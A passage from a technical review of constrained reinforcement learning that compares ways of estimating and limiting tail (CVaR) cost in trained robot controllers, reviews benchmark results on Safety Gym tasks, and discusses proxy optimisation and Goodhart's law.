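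In tests with 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds, the plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze, while the combined method quickly settled on the longer, safer route. In a landing simulator with a noisy bonus on the right, only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time. It also had the best CVaR_0.2 of the methods tested. The 2024 mixture policy improved only slightly on the plain gradient. On a pendulum-balancing task, the plain gradient learned to avoid the noisy region, but slowly.

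Luo and Delage modified these tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise. Their policies ignore the reward collected so far, so they can miss the best static-CVaR policy. It is an open question whether the VaR updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. Reducing ω to zero during training would leave the ordinary CVaR gradient, with its usual convergence properties and noise. The critic's quantiles are approximations and may be more optimistic than the true ones.

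### The Gaussian critic

A simpler critic predicts only the mean and variance of future cost and assumes a Gaussian distribution. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) used this approach to train simulated cars, because estimating CVaR by sampling at every update would have taken too much computation. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) applied it to safety costs in Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, a version of SAC in which the multiplier λ responds to an estimate of CVaR.

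For a Gaussian cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

CVaR_α = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.1 the constant multiplying σ is about 1.755. In WCSAC, μ and σ describe discounted cost from each visited state, so the per-step use of CVaR adds its own error even if the Gaussian assumption is correct.

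The assumption fails badly for policy B. Its mean cost is 10 and its variance is 0.1 × 100² − 10² = 900, so σ is 30. The formula gives 10 + 1.755 × 30 = 62.7, which is 37 per cent below the true CVaR of 100. With a budget of 70, the multiplier would fall even though the true CVaR was over budget. The fitted Gaussian also assigns 37 per cent probability to negative costs, which are impossible.

The formula can err in the other direction too. The three distributions below all have a mean of 10.

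| Distribution of episodic cost | σ | True CVaR_0.1 | Gaussian formula | μ + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in half of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 20 | 27.6 | 40 |
| 100 in 10 per cent, otherwise 0 | 30 | 100 | 62.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 in 1 per cent, otherwise 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 184.6 | 308.5 |

The Gaussian formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. For the last distribution, it overstates CVaR_0.1 but understates CVaR_0.01, giving 275 when the true value is 1,000.

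The abstract of the 2021 paper describes policies optimised so that their worst-case performance satisfies the constraints. In a longer version, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues warn that the Gaussian approximation may underestimate the cost. They tested it on a toy game in which a spy goes on missions, and riskier missions yield more information but leave more traces. When every spy completed 100 missions, the total cost was close to Gaussian, and WCSAC kept CVaR_0.1 within its limit. In another version of the game, spies who had gathered too little information retired after five missions, so costs clustered around two values. With the Gaussian critic, CVaR exceeded the limit at α = 0.1 but stayed within it for α between 0.7 and 1.

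Tangri and Calliess found a much larger error further out in the tail. In their version of the goal task, the cost limit was five standard deviations above the mean cost of a typical trained policy. Under a Gaussian tail, the probability of exceeding that limit would be around one in ten million, but the measured rate was about 1 per cent.

### Quantile critics

A quantile critic can represent distributions of other shapes. Yang and colleagues' version takes a state, an action and a fraction τ, and predicts the cost that a share τ of outcomes will not exceed. Training penalises underprediction and overprediction in the ratio τ to 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, underprediction counts nine times as much as overprediction, so the penalties balance when about one outcome in ten exceeds the prediction. To estimate CVaR_0.1, the algorithm averages predictions for random values of τ between 0.9 and 1.

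In the spy game with two clusters of costs, this critic kept CVaR within the limit at every α tested. But as α fell, the policies stayed further below the limit and gave up more reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression may estimate the shape of a distribution less accurately than its mean.

The training loss can also introduce bias. A Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below a threshold κ, replaces the exact quantile penalty to make learning easier. For policy B at τ = 0.95, the true quantile is 100. The exact minimiser of the Huber loss is about 99.5 if κ is 1, but 68 if κ is 100 or more. The bias is small if κ is small compared with the costs, although bootstrapping can pass errors from one state to another.

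The critic learns about the worst outcomes only from the few bad episodes in its data, so it can underestimate the tail if those episodes don't represent it. Its estimate is therefore not a bound, even though a large enough network could in theory fit any cost distribution.

### An upper bound from two numbers

The last column of the table contains an upper bound on CVaR_0.1 for every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. To derive it, let m be the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The remaining episodes must then average μ − α(m − μ)/(1 − α) to keep the overall mean at μ. The variance is at least the variance between these two groups, so

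σ² ≥ α(m − μ)²/(1 − α).

Since m is CVaR_α, rearranging gives

CVaR_α ≤ μ + σ √((1 − α)/α).

At α = 0.1, the square root is 3. The two sides are equal when all the episodes within each group cost the same, as they do under policy B. The Gaussian formula therefore underestimates policy B's CVaR by about as much as it can for any distribution with the same mean and variance.

Tangri and Calliess reach the same expression through Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. Their algorithm, Canary, requires

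μ + σ √((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ ℓ,

which guarantees that the cost exceeds the limit ℓ with probability at most ε. It also guarantees that CVaR_ε is at most ℓ.

To estimate the variance, Canary needs the mean of C². Without discounting,

C² = Σ_t (c_t² + 2y_t c_t),

where y_t is the cost incurred before step t. A critic can learn this sum one step at a time if the state includes y_t. The algorithm therefore tracks the cost so far, like the exact CVaR method.

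The bound can be very conservative. If half of all episodes cost 20 and the rest cost nothing, the true CVaR_0.1 is 20 but the bound is 40. With a budget of 25, the algorithm would reject this policy even though its CVaR is within the budget. For the distribution with a cost of 1,000 in 1 per cent of episodes, the bound is 308.5, while the earlier bound E[C]/α gives the exact value of 100.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with 30 random seeds per task and a target of exceeding the cost limit in at most 2 per cent of episodes (ε = 0.02). In the goal task, Canary's policies exceeded the limit in 1.1 per cent of episodes on average and earned a reward of 4.0. Policies from an algorithm with a CVaR constraint exceeded it in 1.5 per cent and earned 6.4. Under each method, 87 per cent of seeds met the target. On a small frozen-lake grid, 87 per cent of Canary's seeds met the target, compared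 with 53 per cent for the CVaR algorithm, but Canary again earned less reward.

The guarantee did not apply to all of these policies. At ε = 0.02, Canary requires the limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. In the goal task and a task with a four-legged robot, the policies from every seed still violated this constraint at the end. The policies that met the 2 per cent target did so because the inequality is loose for their cost distributions.

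The guarantee also depends on knowing the true mean and variance. If a batch from policy B contains no bad episodes, the estimated mean and standard deviation are both zero, and so is the supposed upper bound. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative noise of their estimates shrinks as the number of episodes with any cost grows. This is a large advantage over the sampled CVaR gradient when most episodes have some cost, but it is no advantage for policy B at α = 0.1, because only one episode in ten does.

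### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a tail that contains almost no data. It models the costs above a threshold u that is lower than VaR_α, so that more episodes contribute. For many distributions, the excess above a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale b and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. If s is the probability of exceeding u divided by α, then

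CVaR_α ≈ u + b/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

and when ξ = 0 this becomes u + b(1 + log s).

Suppose 10 per cent of episodes cost more than 50, and that these costs exceed 50 by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Matching these two moments gives ξ = 0 and b = 20, so the estimate of CVaR_0.001 is 162. If the standard deviation were 30 instead, ξ would be 0.28 and the estimate would rise to 257. Very bad episodes largely determine the standard deviation, so a few of them can change the estimate a great deal.

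Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use this formula to train neural networks. Their method differentiates the objective with respect to all policy parameters at once, whereas an earlier method had to re-evaluate it separately for each parameter. They prove that the estimate converges to the true CVaR as the number of episodes above u grows, if the excess follows a generalised Pareto distribution exactly and ξ is below one half. Their algorithm chooses the threshold with a goodness-of-fit test and uses the sampled CVaR if no threshold passes. They note that passing the test does not prove that the tail has the assumed form.

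The result is an approximation that can be too high or too low. Policy B does not fit the model at all, because its bad episodes all cost exactly 100, so their excess has no variance. Episodes in the goal task cannot cost more than 1,000, but a fit with ξ of zero or more puts no upper limit on cost.

In the main experiment, a trader tries to offset losses on an option, with α = 0.001. Over four training runs, the extreme-value method at first reduced validation CVaR faster than ordinary CVaR training, but the two methods gave similar results after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the policies on market scenarios in the top 0.1 per cent by option payoff. The average loss in these scenarios was 10.0 with extreme-value training and 17.5 with ordinary CVaR training. Because the scenarios were selected by payoff, they may not be each policy's own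 worst episodes. The researchers caution that the result does not show an equal reduction in overall risk.

### Penalising disagreement between critics

Hou and colleagues' algorithm, BCPPO, adds to PPO five critics that predict mean cost. Each critic trains on a different random selection of the data, and the algorithm penalises actions on which the critics disagree. They derive the penalty from a formula for option prices, but it simplifies to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

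Disagreement tends to be greater where training data are scarce. When the researchers removed one region of the data and retrained the critics, disagreement identified that region more reliably than when they removed the same amount of data at random. But disagreement does not measure the spread of outcomes. Five perfect critics would all predict a mean of 10 for policy B, so the penalty would be zero even though CVaR_0.1 is 100. The penalty also has no effect when λ is zero, which can happen whenever the mean cost is within budget. Hou and colleagues state that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a bound.

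They tested whether the penalty at least influences training as intended. They made two copies of each of nine partly trained policies and updated both on the same data in the same order, with the penalty switched on for only one. They then compared how the two updates changed action probabilities in states not used in the updates.

In the five cases where λ was positive, the penalty made high-disagreement actions relatively less likely. After adjustment for predicted mean cost, the average rank correlation was −0.119 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.216 to −0.039). In the four cases where λ was zero, the two copies stayed identical, as expected.

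The researchers decided in advance that success would also require a clearly negative slope in a linear regression. The estimated slope was −0.110, but its confidence interval ran from −0.520 to 0.168, so the test did not meet their criterion. They conclude that the test establishes the direction of one update but not a lower CVaR in the final policy.

Longer training runs support that caution. Hou and colleagues trained policies with and without the penalty for 500,000 steps, using five seeds and an artificial cost with occasional spikes. With the penalty, the average CVaR_0.05 of cost per step fell from 0.550 to 0.515 in a box-pushing task but rose from 0.356 to 0.414 in a button-pressing task. The differences between seeds were much larger than either change. Each policy's CVaR_0.05 came from only 20 test episodes, so it was just the cost of the worst one.

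## How large is the gap in trained controllers?

In the most direct measurements so far, the worst tenth of a trained robot's episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget on navigation tasks. Most of those robots also had a mean cost over budget, so part of the excess comes from training that didn't meet its target. In some walking and running tasks, training on the usual surrogate, discounted expected cost, produced policies that kept tail cost within budget. None of these experiments separates the effect of discounting from that of averaging, but a fairly simple design could.

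### Scoring by the average

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, they recommended three metrics: average return per episode, average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps and so includes harm done while the robot is still learning. They rank every policy whose average cost exceeds the limit below every policy that meets it, and their violation score is zero for any average within the limit. Policy B from the earlier example, which has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, would therefore get a violation score of zero.

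They noticed a similar problem with the cost rate, which can be the same for a steady training run and one that swings between high and low costs. Average episodic cost also hides swings between episodes.

Later work mostly followed the same practice. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite, as built around budgets for expected cumulative cost. *CSPO* (2026) defines its constraint on discounted cost, then plots average episodic cost against the limit. But *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that such a limit does not guarantee the cost of any single run.

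Researchers sometimes also use discounting by convention. The theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) is undiscounted, but the experiments use γ = 0.99 to match the baseline algorithms.

### Tail costs in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail for five standard algorithms. Three are Lagrangian versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO. The others are constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates the cost penalty from scratch at each update, and FOCOPS, a related method with simpler updates. All five constrain expected cost and use discounted critics, but Tetteh and Fleming do not report the discount factors.

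PointGoal1 is the goal task described earlier. PointGoal2 adds more hazards and some fragile objects, and in PointButton1 the robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. Episodes last 1,000 steps, the budget is 25, and each finished policy runs for 100 test episodes.

The last two columns below split the tail cost, as a multiple of the budget, into two factors. Mean cost divided by the budget shows how far training missed its own constraint, and CVaR_0.1 divided by mean cost shows how much worse the tail was than the average.

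| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 | Mean ÷ budget | CVaR_0.1 ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
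| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 2.0 | 8.9 |

None of these policies is tail-safe, and only CPO has a mean within budget. In the other eight rows, training failed to meet its own constraint, which is a problem regardless of the tail. The mismatched objective still accounts for much of the excess. If all of TRPO-Lagrangian's costs on PointGoal1 were scaled down proportionally until the mean was exactly 25, CVaR_0.1 would still be about 59, more than twice the budget.

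CPO is the clearest example of a policy that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail. Safety Gym's ranking rule would put it first on PointGoal1, although three other policies have lower tail costs. But CPO earned a return of only 2.9, while the best policies earned over 25, so it was hardly doing the task.

Short training may explain some of the failures to meet the mean constraint. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained the same type of robot for ten million. Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods more or less reliably met the mean constraint and that CPO almost never did, which is the reverse of the pattern in the table. The tests also used each policy's average action instead of the random actions it took during training, which can change the cost.

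The figures come from small samples. Most rows are averages of three runs, but the highest, 455, comes from a single run. In a separate comparison in the same paper, that combination averaged 475 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 111.

### Stronger constraints on the same task

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to force the tail down with four families of constraint, in 38 training runs:

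- Feasibility gating (13 runs) uses a critic that predicts the worst violation still to come. In one version, the policy pursues reward where the critic predicts safety and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere.
- Budget as state (4 runs) shows the policy what fraction of its budget remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- The tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) keeps an ordinary critic for mean cost but updates λ from the tail of the ten most recent training episodes.
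- The quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and penalises the average of the highest ones.

Return collapsed before tail costs reached a safe level. As the penalty on cost grew, return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero while CVaR_0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families tested had returns near zero and tail costs between 200 and 420. The evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of runs, because each configuration had one seed and only 17 policies, including an unconstrained one, were given the standard test after training.

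One explanation the researchers offer is that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so any strong penalty also discourages the task. The surrogates may also contribute. In the tail-driven family, a bad tail raises λ, but λ multiplies a prediction of discounted mean cost. This pushes the policy harder towards a low mean, which makes the tail worse on the curve from A to B. The signal is also noisy, since CVaR_0.1 of ten episodes is the cost of the worst one. The quantile critic applies CVaR to discounted cost separately in each state, which is not the static CVaR of the episode.

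Budget as state comes closest to the exact method, because the policy's input includes the cost so far. But it is designed to keep every episode within budget, which is stricter than tail safety. The failure of all four families therefore doesn't rule out a tail-safe policy with a good return.

### Where training on the mean was enough

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks from the same suite, in which simulated robots earn reward for moving forward. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the cost in locomotion comes from exceeding a speed limit, while in navigation it comes from touching or displacing a hazard or leaving a safe region.

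For these tests, Tetteh and Fleming built a controller called OQ-SAC. It has three cost critics, each predicting 16 quantiles of discounted cost. Its penalty averages the highest four quantiles, so it trains on the worst quarter of outcomes. While collecting data, it shifts each action towards options whose critic estimates are promising but uncertain. The multiplier λ stays fixed at a value chosen for each task.

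The table gives mean cost and then CVaR_0.1, averaged over seeds.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 / 0 | 308 / 597 | 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 0.1 / 1.0 | 70 / 97 | 7.5 / 18 |
| Ant | 0.9 / 0.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 | 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 2.4 / 10.7 | 1.6 / 6.8 | 52 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 58 / 358 | 55 / 475 | 90 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 99 / 397 | 45 / 245 | 71 / 242 |
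| CarButton1 | 88 / 468 | 49 / 331 | 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | 20 / 204 | 8 / 76 | 49 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d, where the fifth reached 28.3. It was not tail-safe on any navigation task. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, was tail-safe on every seed for Ant and Walker2d. The worst locomotion failures were mostly due to a high mean cost. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 548 and a tail cost only 6 per cent higher, so nearly every episode had a high cost.

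The researchers also ran OQ-SAC with a plain mean in place of the quantile average, so that it penalised an estimate of discounted expected cost at γ = 0.99, the surrogate that can fail in theory. This version was tail-safe on all three seeds of both tasks they tried, HalfCheetah and Hopper, so a CVaR surrogate was unnecessary on those tasks. On Hopper it had a CVaR_0.1 of 0.5 and a return of 1,246, compared with 1.0 and 877 for the full method. A CVaR surrogate was not sufficient either, because WCSAC, which penalises a Gaussian estimate of CVaR, had a tail cost of 180 on Hopper. The comparison with WCSAC is loose, since it used a fixed λ of 5 and OQ-SAC used 30.

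A single-seed test with ordinary Lagrangian methods suggests the same. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when its training budget fell from 25 to 10, and on Hopper when it fell to 5. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper at 5, but not on HalfCheetah at any tested budget.

These successes fit the earlier bound, under which any policy with a mean cost of at most 2.5 is tail-safe at a budget of 25. OQ-SAC achieved mean costs this low because a robot can run just below the speed limit and still earn most of its reward. Discounting probably matters little here too, since speeding incurs its cost almost immediately.

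Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, one OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were both safe and high-return.

Another experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed and a fixed λ. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR_0.1 rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, the robot had a return of −0.4 and kept 94 per cent of its episodes within budget, yet CVaR_0.1 was 116. The six episodes over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177.

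### Lower means with worse tails

In the navigation rows of the second table, some algorithms with lower mean cost had higher tail cost. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest mean cost, followed by OQ-SAC and then PPO-Lagrangian, but the order for tail cost was the reverse. On CarButton1, OQ-SAC had a lower mean cost than PPO-Lagrangian but a higher tail cost. On PointPush1, the ranking was the same for both measures.

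These comparisons are between algorithms with three seeds each, and the tail costs vary a lot between seeds. They are evidence that mean and CVaR can rank real trained policies differently. They do not show the mean falling while the tail rises within one training run, as they do on the constructed curve from A to B.

Tetteh and Fleming report the most extreme ratio, 10.2, for OQ-SAC on PointPush1, the box-pushing task. It comes from rounded figures, 204 and 20, so the true ratio is between 9.9 and the maximum of 10. More than 99 per cent of the total cost therefore fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

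The return was −0.1, so the robot was not moving the box either. Other policies with very high ratios also had returns close to zero, including SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 and PointPush1. Perhaps a heavily penalised robot learns to stay still, which is safe in most layouts, but occasionally stops in a hazard and stays there for hundreds of steps.

### Better tails on easier terms

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported tail costs on versions of two of these tasks. OQ-SAC derives from that paper's algorithm, ORAC, which adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC because a cautious robot may never try a route that would turn out to be safe.

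Episodes lasted 400 steps with a budget of 10, which allows the same share of unsafe steps as 25 in 1,000. Each algorithm trained for five million steps on ten seeds. These are the results on PointGoal1, with the training α in brackets.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| WCSAC (0.5) | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
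| ORAC (0.5) | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| WCSAC (0.25) | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| ORAC (0.25) | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

ORAC brought the cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the budget and earned only about 7 per cent less return than SAC-Lagrangian. So return need not collapse, at least on this version of PointGoal1. But this setting was easier, with a milder α, shorter episodes and five times as much training. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon also covers a quarter of a 400-step episode, compared with a tenth of a 1,000-step one.

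The CVaR surrogate reduced costs overall rather than specifically in the tail. Mean cost was 68 per cent lower with ORAC (0.5) than with SAC-Lagrangian, and CVaR_0.25 was 60 per cent lower. A constraint of about 5 on mean cost might have worked equally well, but McCarthy and colleagues did not test one.

The paper's appendix contains a cleaner example of the gap than any navigation result in the first table. A version of WCSAC with a different CVaR estimate did the task and met the mean budget, with a return of 34.9 and a mean cost of 8.0, but its CVaR_0.25 was 19.7, about twice the budget.

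Another test used a maze in which discounting has almost no effect. Episodes last at most 100 steps and the cost discount is 0.9999, so even the last step keeps 99 per cent of its weight. A guard is present in 15 per cent of episodes. The short route costs 2, or 20 if the guard is present, and a longer route always costs 4. The short route's mean cost is 4.7, which is within the budget of 5, but the algorithms that use CVaR train on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which all cost 20 on that route.

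SAC-Lagrangian chose the short route on every seed, while WCSAC learned the long route on 60 per cent of seeds and ORAC on all of them. When the guard appeared in only 10 per cent of episodes, WCSAC learned the long route on 30 per cent of seeds and ORAC on 80 per cent. Averaging costs can therefore be enough to make a trained controller choose the route with the higher worst-case costs, even though SAC-Lagrangian behaved exactly as its objective specified.

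The gap is small in some tasks. McCarthy and colleagues also trained controllers to heat and cool a simulated building through random power cuts, with a cost limit of 720. The SAC-Lagrangian controller had a mean cost of 773 and a CVaR_0.05 of 861, which is 11 per cent higher.

### Evidence on the discount

To isolate the effect of discounting, an experimenter would train one algorithm at several cost discounts and score every policy on undiscounted cost. An early comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SaFormer*, came close. They trained controllers from fixed datasets of recorded HalfCheetah runs, using total joint torque as the cost, and set the cost discount to 0.99 in one experiment and 1 in the other. Their method, also called SaFormer, predicts actions from a sequence that includes the remaining cost allowance. It met the limit on all three datasets in both experiments.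 The strongest competing method, the critic-based CPQ, had costs within 10 of the discounted limit of 400 on every dataset but exceeded all three undiscounted limits by 58 to 108.

Each policy was evaluated with the same discount it was trained with, so these results don't show how discounted training affects undiscounted cost. They do support the earlier point that critics have trouble without discounting.

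In the same data, discounting reverses the ranking of two controllers, which the paper does not discuss. The researchers reported the cost of an unconstrained controller trained on each dataset, with and without discounting. The one trained on the "medium-replay" data had a higher discounted cost than the one trained on the "medium-expert" data, 436 against 430, but a lower undiscounted cost, 4,449 against 4,479. These differences are around 1 per cent. Torque is a fairly steady cost, and the undiscounted totals are all 10.2 to 10.4 times the discounted ones, close to the factor of 10 for perfectly even costs.

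Among later studies, *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. It argues that discounted cost leads algorithms to learn policies that are safe in the short term but not the long term, a claim that *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats. The ACPO algorithm constrains the long-run average cost per step, which weights all steps equally. The paper compares it with CPO and other methods trained at γ = 0.999, and scores them all on averages over 1,000 steps. In a task where a simple robot gathers objects, ACPO earned 52.5 per cent more reward than CPO without violating the constraint more.

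However, ACPO also differs from CPO in how it estimates advantages and recovers from violations, and it removes the discount from the reward as well as the cost. Agnihotri and colleagues included another undiscounted method, a version of TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty. On four of the harder tasks it did about as badly as discounted PPO, earning low reward and violating constraints, so removing the discount was evidently not enough on those tasks. They did not measure CVaR, and γ = 0.999 has an effective horizon as long as the test, so they could not have seen much of the harm expected at γ = 0.99.

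A theoretical result indicates how much the choice of γ might matter. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable limit on cumulative cost keeps the probability of entering an unsafe state below a chosen δ. With discounting, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), where T is the episode length. For 1,000 steps, this excess is of order 10δ at γ = 0.99 and δ at γ = 0.999. A designer can restore the exact guarantee by tightening the limit, but at γ = 0.99 this makes the permitted rate of unsafe steps about 2,300 times smaller.

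### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two differences between the surrogate and the evaluated objective suggest an experiment with four versions of one algorithm. Let C_γ be the discounted cost of an episode counted from its start, and η the VaR of whichever cost the version uses. The cost term in the training objective would be the expectation of:

| | Mean | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|
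| Discounted | C_γ | η + (C_γ − η)^+/0.1 |
| Undiscounted | C | η + (C − η)^+/0.1 |

An experiment needs to include all four combinations of discounted or undiscounted cost with the mean or CVaR. In the example with routes A and B, only undiscounted CVaR prefers A, and the other three objectives prefer B. An experimenter who started from the discounted mean and changed only the discounting or only the risk measure would see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

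Everything else should stay the same, including the reward discount. Each policy should take the time step and its cost so far as inputs, because the best policy for static CVaR may depend on them. The experimenter would train each version at several fixed values of λ, which would avoid converting a budget between discounted and undiscounted scales, then plot undiscounted CVaR_0.1 against return and compare versions at equal return.

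Critics are less accurate without discounting, which could make the undiscounted versions perform worse for reasons unrelated to their objectives. Estimating every gradient from complete episodes would treat the four versions alike, but the estimates would be noisier. If they are too noisy, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) describes an undiscounted critic for the mean. This critic subtracts the average cost per step from each observed cost, which keeps its predictions finite without a discount. The paper uses it to adapt CPO to average-cost constraints, but does not compare the result with discounted CPO.

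A fifth version should use the common form of the discounted update, which omits the outer factor γ^t and so still trains on late steps. Without it, the experiment would overestimate the harm from discounting.

Scoring every finished policy on all four measures would distinguish a bad objective from failed optimisation. If the policy trained on discounted mean cost has the lowest discounted mean but a worse CVaR than the others, the objective is at fault. If another version beats it on discounted mean cost as well, its training failed. The comparisons at equal return would then point to a cause:

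| Versions with a safer tail | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| Both CVaR versions | Averaging over episodes |
| Both undiscounted versions | Discounting |
| Only undiscounted CVaR | Either one is enough to cause it |
| None | The task, or the optimisation |

The tasks should include PointGoal1; a speed-limit task, where all four versions would probably agree; and a task like the choice between routes A and B, where an early decision leads to a late cost.

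In the navigation tests by Tetteh and Fleming, the standard deviation of CVaR_0.1 across seeds was often about 50. With that much variation, an experimenter would need about 16 seeds of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 50 between two versions, so three seeds would not be enough. Testing five versions on three tasks at six values of λ would then take 1,440 training runs. Lim and Yoo have rebuilt the exploration tasks from Safety Gym to run on graphics processors, which cuts training time substantially and would make an experiment of this size more practical.

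## When does more optimisation of a proxy harm the true objective?

Optimising a proxy becomes harmful when further improvements to it make the true objective worse. In one theory, the cause is the geometry of the set of possible policies, and in another it is the size of rare errors in the proxy. Discounted cost and CVaR only partly fit each theory's assumptions.

### Misspecification or Goodhart's law?

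On one view, the gap between discounted cost and CVaR is misspecification, because the two formulas rank routes A and B differently before any training and an engineer could find the problem by calculating both. On the other view, it is Goodhart's law, because the two measures agree over ordinary policies and diverge only under optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, which requires the two to be related beforehand.

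The navigation tests by Tetteh and Fleming give weak evidence that mean cost tracks CVaR_0.1 more closely among policies that can do the task. For the seven of nine policies in the first table of their results with a return above 5, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.89. Adding the other two policies, which hardly did the task, lowers it to 0.58. The evidence is weak because the policies come from three different tasks and the means are undiscounted.

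Both descriptions can be true of the same case, but they suggest different remedies. On the curve from A to B, CVaR improves at first, so stopping training early would help. In the variant where the risk of the cramped corner grows in proportion to x, CVaR gets worse from the start. There is no later collapse for early stopping to prevent, so the engineer has to change the surrogate.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and they fit this case to different degrees:

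- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors. This happens when an engineer picks the best of several policies from a few test episodes each. More episodes would shrink the effect, but they would not change the ranking of A and B.
- Extremal: optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Discounted cost likewise tracks total cost while harm comes early or evenly, and fails once most of the remaining harm comes late. This is the closest match.
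- Causal: an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. A policy that delays 20 unsafe steps by 500 steps divides their discounted cost by about 150 and leaves their total cost at 20.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. This does not describe a training algorithm, but it could describe a company that wants its controller to pass a safety test.

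### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn from improvement to harm geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

f(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The expected discounted return is then the sum of f(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in f, which makes the geometry simple.

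Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. In a task with one state and three actions, the points fill a triangle with a corner for each action. In general, the points fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A task with 100 states and five actions has a polytope of 400 dimensions.

A reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which moving the point raises the return fastest. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is measured after projecting both onto the space that contains the polytope. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

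Suppose, in two dimensions, that the proxy rises fastest to the east and the true reward rises fastest to the north-east, 45 degrees away. Each reward rises by 1 for every unit moved in its own best direction. An optimiser that starts inside the polytope first moves due east, and each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. This first stretch improves both rewards whenever the angle between their best directions is below 90 degrees.

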